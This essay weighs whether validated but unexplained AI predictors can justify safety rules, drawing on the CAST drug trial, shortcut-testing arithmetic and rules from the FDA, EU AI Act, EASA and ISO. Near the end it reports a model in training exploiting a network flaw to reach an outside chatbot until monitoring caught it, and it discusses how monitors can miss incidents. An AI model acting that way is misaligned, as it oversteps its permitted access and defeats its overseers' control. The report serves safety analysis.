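Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining a network piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. This understanding could reveal failures nobody had thought to test for. But if every safety rule required it, hospitals would have to switch off sepsis alerts that have reduced deaths in trials.

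### A plausible mechanism that misled doctors

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism by which it could do so. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, since a correlation may come from a common cause, and a real mechanism may have too little effect to matter or be outweighed by another.

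Their thesis is about the hazard mechanism, so explaining how a neural network computes its score would not satisfy it. The thesis is also about causal claims, so it applies most directly to what a rule's action will achieve. A forecast of which factories will have accidents is not a causal claim, but evidence of a mechanism can still help people judge whether the forecast will hold elsewhere.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows the risk of trusting a mechanism without statistical evidence. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors reasonably expected them to save lives, and many prescribed them for this reason.

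CAST accepted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then assigned them at random to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The 1991 report gave these results after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. An explanation can be correct at every step that people have checked and still omit a fatal effect.

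Suppose a predictor uses vibration to forecast accidents, and engineers can explain why a vibrating machine might break. A safety rule that requires operators to damp the vibration may still fail if a cracked shaft is causing it, because damping makes the machine quieter without repairing the shaft. Neither validating the predictor nor correctly explaining how it detects vibration would reveal this problem.

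CAST doesn't justify dismissing evidence about mechanisms altogether, though it is sometimes used that way. It fits Russo and Williamson's view that doctors need evidence about both mechanisms and outcomes, since the doctors had a plausible mechanism but no good evidence about deaths. It gives stronger support to London's preference for trials over theories, because a trial of fewer than 1,500 patients was enough to correct the mistake. No such trial is possible for most industrial disasters, so people have to rely on mechanisms in those cases, even though mechanisms can mislead.

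### When people stand between the score and the decision

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations, because an accurate model does not always lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a model that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the model.

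People can also trust a model too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate model spent less time on each candidate and made worse decisions than those with a 75% accurate model.

These studies show that a benchmark score cannot replace testing people and the model together, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the model's output came with a heat map. But they also report studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a model, and one in which uninformative explanations produced similar levels of trust.

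A hospital can treat an explanation as one more part of the system to test. Radiologists may use a heat map to check a particular spot on the lung, even if the map would never show that the model relies on signs of which scanner took the image.

Buijsman accepts that current explanations often fall short, and suggests giving opaque models a supporting role in which people can still explain the final decision without referring to the model. An inspectorate could use a score to choose which factories to visit, but close a factory only because of a hazard an inspector has found. The owner can then challenge the evidence for the closure, which matters even if the predictor is very accurate. This doesn't help with a rule that shuts down a machine automatically, because nobody has time to find a separate reason.

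### Excluding the likely shortcuts

An intermediate position is that a safety rule needs evidence that excludes the likely shortcuts, but not a full explanation of its predictor. Grote comes close to this in *The Allure of Simplicity*, which treats opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it prevents them from working in new settings or from helping doctors decide well. The evidence can come from a paired edit, a test at a site where the cue is no longer linked to the label, or a readable model. The test should be one that a sound predictor would probably pass and a predictor that uses the shortcut would probably fail.

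Bayes' rule shows why this matters more than the number of tests:

odds of a shortcut after a pass = odds before × P(pass | shortcut) / P(pass | no shortcut)

Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a predictor owes its score to a shortcut. With invented pass rates, the three tests below would change that estimate as follows:

| Test that the predictor passes | Pass rate with the shortcut | Pass rate without it | Chance of a shortcut after a pass |
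|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out cases | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Another hospital with similar habits | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| A site where the cue no longer matches the label | 10% | 90% | 5% |

In the earlier choice between two cancer models, the opaque one was better if the chance of a shortcut was below 25%. Passing the first or second test would not justify choosing it, but passing the third would.

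How low the chance must be depends on the stakes. If a rule brings benefit B when the predictor is sound and harm H when it relies on a shortcut, the rule is worth adopting when

chance of a shortcut < B / (B + H)

For a rule that only chooses sites to inspect, a shortcut might do about as much harm as a sound predictor would do good. The chance that the predictor relies on a shortcut then has to be below 50%, so even the original 30% would be acceptable. If a mistaken pressure limit would do a thousand times more harm than a sound one would do good, that chance has to be below about 0.1%. Sullivan similarly concludes in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that models need both stricter external validation and more transparency where mistakes are more harmful.

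The harm also depends on how quickly people can reverse the rule. If a shortcut does the same damage every month, a rule the inspectorate withdraws after three months does a twentieth as much harm as one that stays in place for five years. A hospital can switch off an alert in a day, but a city that closed a fire station because of a predictor's forecasts may need years to reopen it.

Monitoring reduces the harm only if it can detect the failure. In the factory example, inspectors found hazards at flagged factories at the same rate before and after employers began to hide incidents. Among unflagged factories, the share with a hazard rose from 2.4% to 6.6%. If the inspectorate also visited 100 unflagged factories at random, it would expect to find hazards at about seven, compared with about two before the hiding began, which would be a good reason to investigate.

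Rudin could object that this position gives opaque models too much credit, because testers can exclude only the shortcuts they think of. A readable model shows every input it uses, including ones that nobody suspected. This is a strong reason to build a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it is much more accurate. The argument is weaker for images, because even a simple list of pixels would mean nothing to a reader.

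A reliabilist could object that these tests are just better validation, so the original argument still holds. That is largely true if "validation" includes tests designed to expose particular shortcuts. But choosing the tests requires some knowledge of the hazard and the records, and a predictor that passes them is no longer completely unexplained. For example, if a paired edit leaves the score unchanged, that is evidence that the model does not use the edited input. The claim that explanations add nothing is therefore plausible only for a complete explanation of the model.

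When the stakes are highest, ruling out the likely shortcuts may not be enough. Three independent tests as strong as the third one in the table would reduce the chance of a shortcut from 30% to about 0.06%, which is low enough for the pressure limit. But the tests would not be independent if the same people had designed them all, because a predictor that relied on a cue none of them had thought of could pass all three. A regulator would need another reason to believe the limit was safe, such as an engineer's analysis of how pressure affects the pipes.

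## What regulators and safety standards ask for

Regulators of drugs, medical software and aircraft have rules or proposals on how far evidence that a product works can make up for a missing explanation of how it works. US drug law goes furthest in accepting evidence of performance alone. Since 1962, a company seeking to sell a new drug has had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works, but the company need not know how. Federal labelling rules reserve a section of the label for the drug's mechanism, where an unknown mechanism must be disclosed as unknown.

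Evidence of how a drug works can support its approval but cannot replace a trial. Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include strong evidence of the drug's mechanism.

Predictors used in medicine often have to meet a weaker standard. Most medical devices, including software, reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device that uses AI can qualify by comparison with one that doesn't use AI, as long as it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A hospital can therefore buy a predictor that no trial has shown to help patients.

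A 2016 US law exempts some software for doctors from device regulation. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. A predictor that nobody can explain should not qualify either, because the exemption replaces FDA review with an explanation that doctors can check.

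### The FDA on AI-enabled devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of nonbinding guidance, warns that a model can learn a shortcut if every diseased patient was scanned on the same machine, or if photographs of melanoma include a ruler. It also warns that these "spurious correlations" are particularly hard to spot when the validation data contain the same confounders.

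The FDA wants test data from sites that played no part in development, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It also asks for separate results by age, sex, race, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Separate results by site would expose a model that only recognises which hospital the data came from.

These requests have two gaps. A model that relies on a spurious cue will pass if the cue predicts the disease at all three sites, as raised shoulders might in COVID-19 X-rays. Subgroups also need not be large enough for statistically reliable results unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. If a model finds 18 of 20 cancers in images from one brand of scanner, its true detection rate for that brand could be from 68% to 99%, so a serious shortcut could go unnoticed.

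Under the draft, manufacturers should also describe how they labeled each patient's true condition, how uncertain that method is, and what information the labeling clinicians had. For a sepsis predictor like Epic's, this would mean disclosing that the label depends partly on whether doctors suspected sepsis.

The FDA asks for enough detail about the model that a competent AI practitioner could build an equivalent one, including the inputs, the architecture, the training method and how the manufacturer chose any cut-off. It calls the model "part of the mechanism of action", a term from pharmacology. But these details don't explain what the model learned. If the model relies on a hospital's watermark, someone could follow the description exactly, build a second model that also relies on it, and still not know that either does.

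Heat maps and similar tools can increase users' confidence in a model, but in its draft the FDA warns that poorly designed ones could "significantly mislead users" and wants manufacturers to test them. It adds that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. For devices that help people make decisions, the FDA wants evidence of how well users perform with the device, such as studies in which radiologists read the same kind of scans with and without it.

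Performance can change after a product goes on sale, so the FDA recommends watching for changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) product. A separate, final FDA guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer gets agreement in advance to specified changes, such as retraining, and to the tests that each new version must pass. Because two models with equal scores can follow different rules, a sensible plan would repeat the tests for shortcuts as well as the benchmark.

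### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work, and AI used as a safety component in certain products that EU law already regulates.

The duties on data come closest to addressing proxy labels. Developers must document where their data came from and what they assume the data measure. A company that trains a model on arrests to predict who will reoffend would have to state that it is using arrests as a proxy for offences, and a reviewer could then challenge that assumption. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and use data suited to the places and conditions where people will use the system.

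The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no general figure. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later predictions. Such a feedback loop can send police patrols to the same district repeatedly. A model that developers retrain only between releases might fall outside this duty, although it would have the same problem.

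Human overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also know that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. None of this requires explaining every step of a network's calculation. An overseer who knows that a model fails on images from one type of scanner may be better prepared than one who has a heat map for every patient.

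People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also require the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role in it and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. It is still uncertain how detailed an explanation must be, but a 2025 judgment on a similar right in EU data protection law gives some indication. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. A company could work that out with a paired edit, without understanding the rest of the model.

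The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

### Aircraft and cars

Engineers can trace the behaviour of conventional aircraft software to written requirements. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so they can't trace its individual weights to requirements in the same way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a different kind of evidence, called learning assurance. It covers how developers chose and labelled the data, how they trained and tested the model, and whether the results hold throughout the conditions the model is intended for.

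In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The explanation should suit the situation. A pilot may need a short warning that a camera-based landing aid is unreliable in fog, while an accident investigator may need a record of its inputs and outputs. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA wants to classify systems by their level of authority and adjust the requirements to their effect on safety.

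Under EASA's approach, a tool that an aviation company uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, a maintenance company might use a model to look for cracks in photographs of engine blades. If an engineer also examines every blade, a shortcut in the model should do little harm. If engineers examine only the blades that the model flags, nobody verifies the ones it clears, and any cracked blade it misses goes back into an engine.

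Most of what regulators ask for is still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A planned second proposal would connect them to existing aviation rules. The proposed third issue of a separate EASA concept paper, open for comment until August 12, 2026, extends its guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

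For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification ISO published in December 2024. It extends two other standards to AI. The older ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the road. A shortcut usually belongs with the second kind, because a model that recognises pedestrians by the crossing beneath them is doing what it learned in training. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, datasets, testing and monitoring in use. Developers who follow it are expected to combine the evidence into an argument that the AI is safe enough. Companies follow it voluntarily, as it is not itself a law.

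### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument of this kind for a whole system. It covers what the system is for and where people will use it, and includes a claim that the system is safe enough for that use, linked to evidence through a series of smaller claims. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator can then look for its weakest step.

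Suppose the maintenance company wants to stop examining every blade and rely on its model. Most of the cracked blades in its data came from one workshop, which photographs everything on a blue mat. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | If the model relies on the mat |
|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1% of cracked blades in photographs like the test set | It found all 300 in the test | The claim is still true |
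| Photographs in use will be like the test set | A list of workshops and cameras | The claim is false at workshops without blue mats |
| It responds to the cracks | Tests of the same blades on different mats | The tests expose the shortcut |
| Staff will notice if it starts to miss cracks | Engineers re-examine a random sample of cleared blades | They may notice only after cracked blades have flown |

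If the company leaves out the third claim, its test result is accurate but no longer supports the conclusion. More testing of the same kind will not repair the argument. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model relies on the mat, in which case it will miss 30% of cracked blades in use. If it otherwise misses 1%, the expected share of missed cracks is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2.5%

Even if a much larger test reduced the 1% to zero, the expected share would still be 1.5%. Photographing cracked blades on different mats would do more to reduce that share, because it tests the weakest step in the argument.

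OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any training run in which a frontier model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

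That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

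A safety case built on these safeguards would depend partly on predictors, because OpenAI uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and automated monitoring to catch misbehaviour. On September 20, a model in training exploited a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. This is better evidence than a staged test because nobody designed the incident to test the monitor, but a list of detected incidents can't show how many the monitor missed.

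OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of incidents independently, together they miss only 1%. If they rely on the same cue and miss the same incidents, together they still miss 10%, so a safety case that counts them as separate layers has to include evidence that they fail in different circumstances.

### Where an unexplained predictor could be acceptable

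None of these regimes sets a general requirement that someone explain every step of a model's calculation. Most would accept a well-validated but unexplained predictor for at least some uses:

| Regime | Likely to accept it for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Diagnosis and alerts | Independent test sites, results for subgroups, and evidence of how people use it |
| US exemption for doctors' software | Nothing | Doctors must be able to review the basis of each recommendation |
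| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | High-risk uses that the Act permits | Documented data, suitable accuracy, human oversight, and an explanation of certain decisions |
| EASA's proposals | Assistance to crews and maintenance staff; automated operation would need much more evidence | Evidence for the stated conditions of use, and explanations suited to the user |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Functions in cars | A sound argument that the AI is safe enough |
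| OpenAI's safety reviews | One layer of protection among several | Evidence that the model and its safeguards are adequate for the next stage |

These rules and standards do not seem to cover a labour inspectorate that ranks factories by risk. Its software is not a medical device, an aircraft part or a car, and the AI Act's listed uses do not include choosing workplaces to inspect. The inspectorate would have to set its own conditions for using the software, such as random visits to factories with low risk scores.

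US rules for nuclear plants are much stricter about operating limits. Engineers could repeat a plant's safety analysis because of a score from a predictor that nobody can explain, but they could not use that score in place of the analysis to set a pressure limit.
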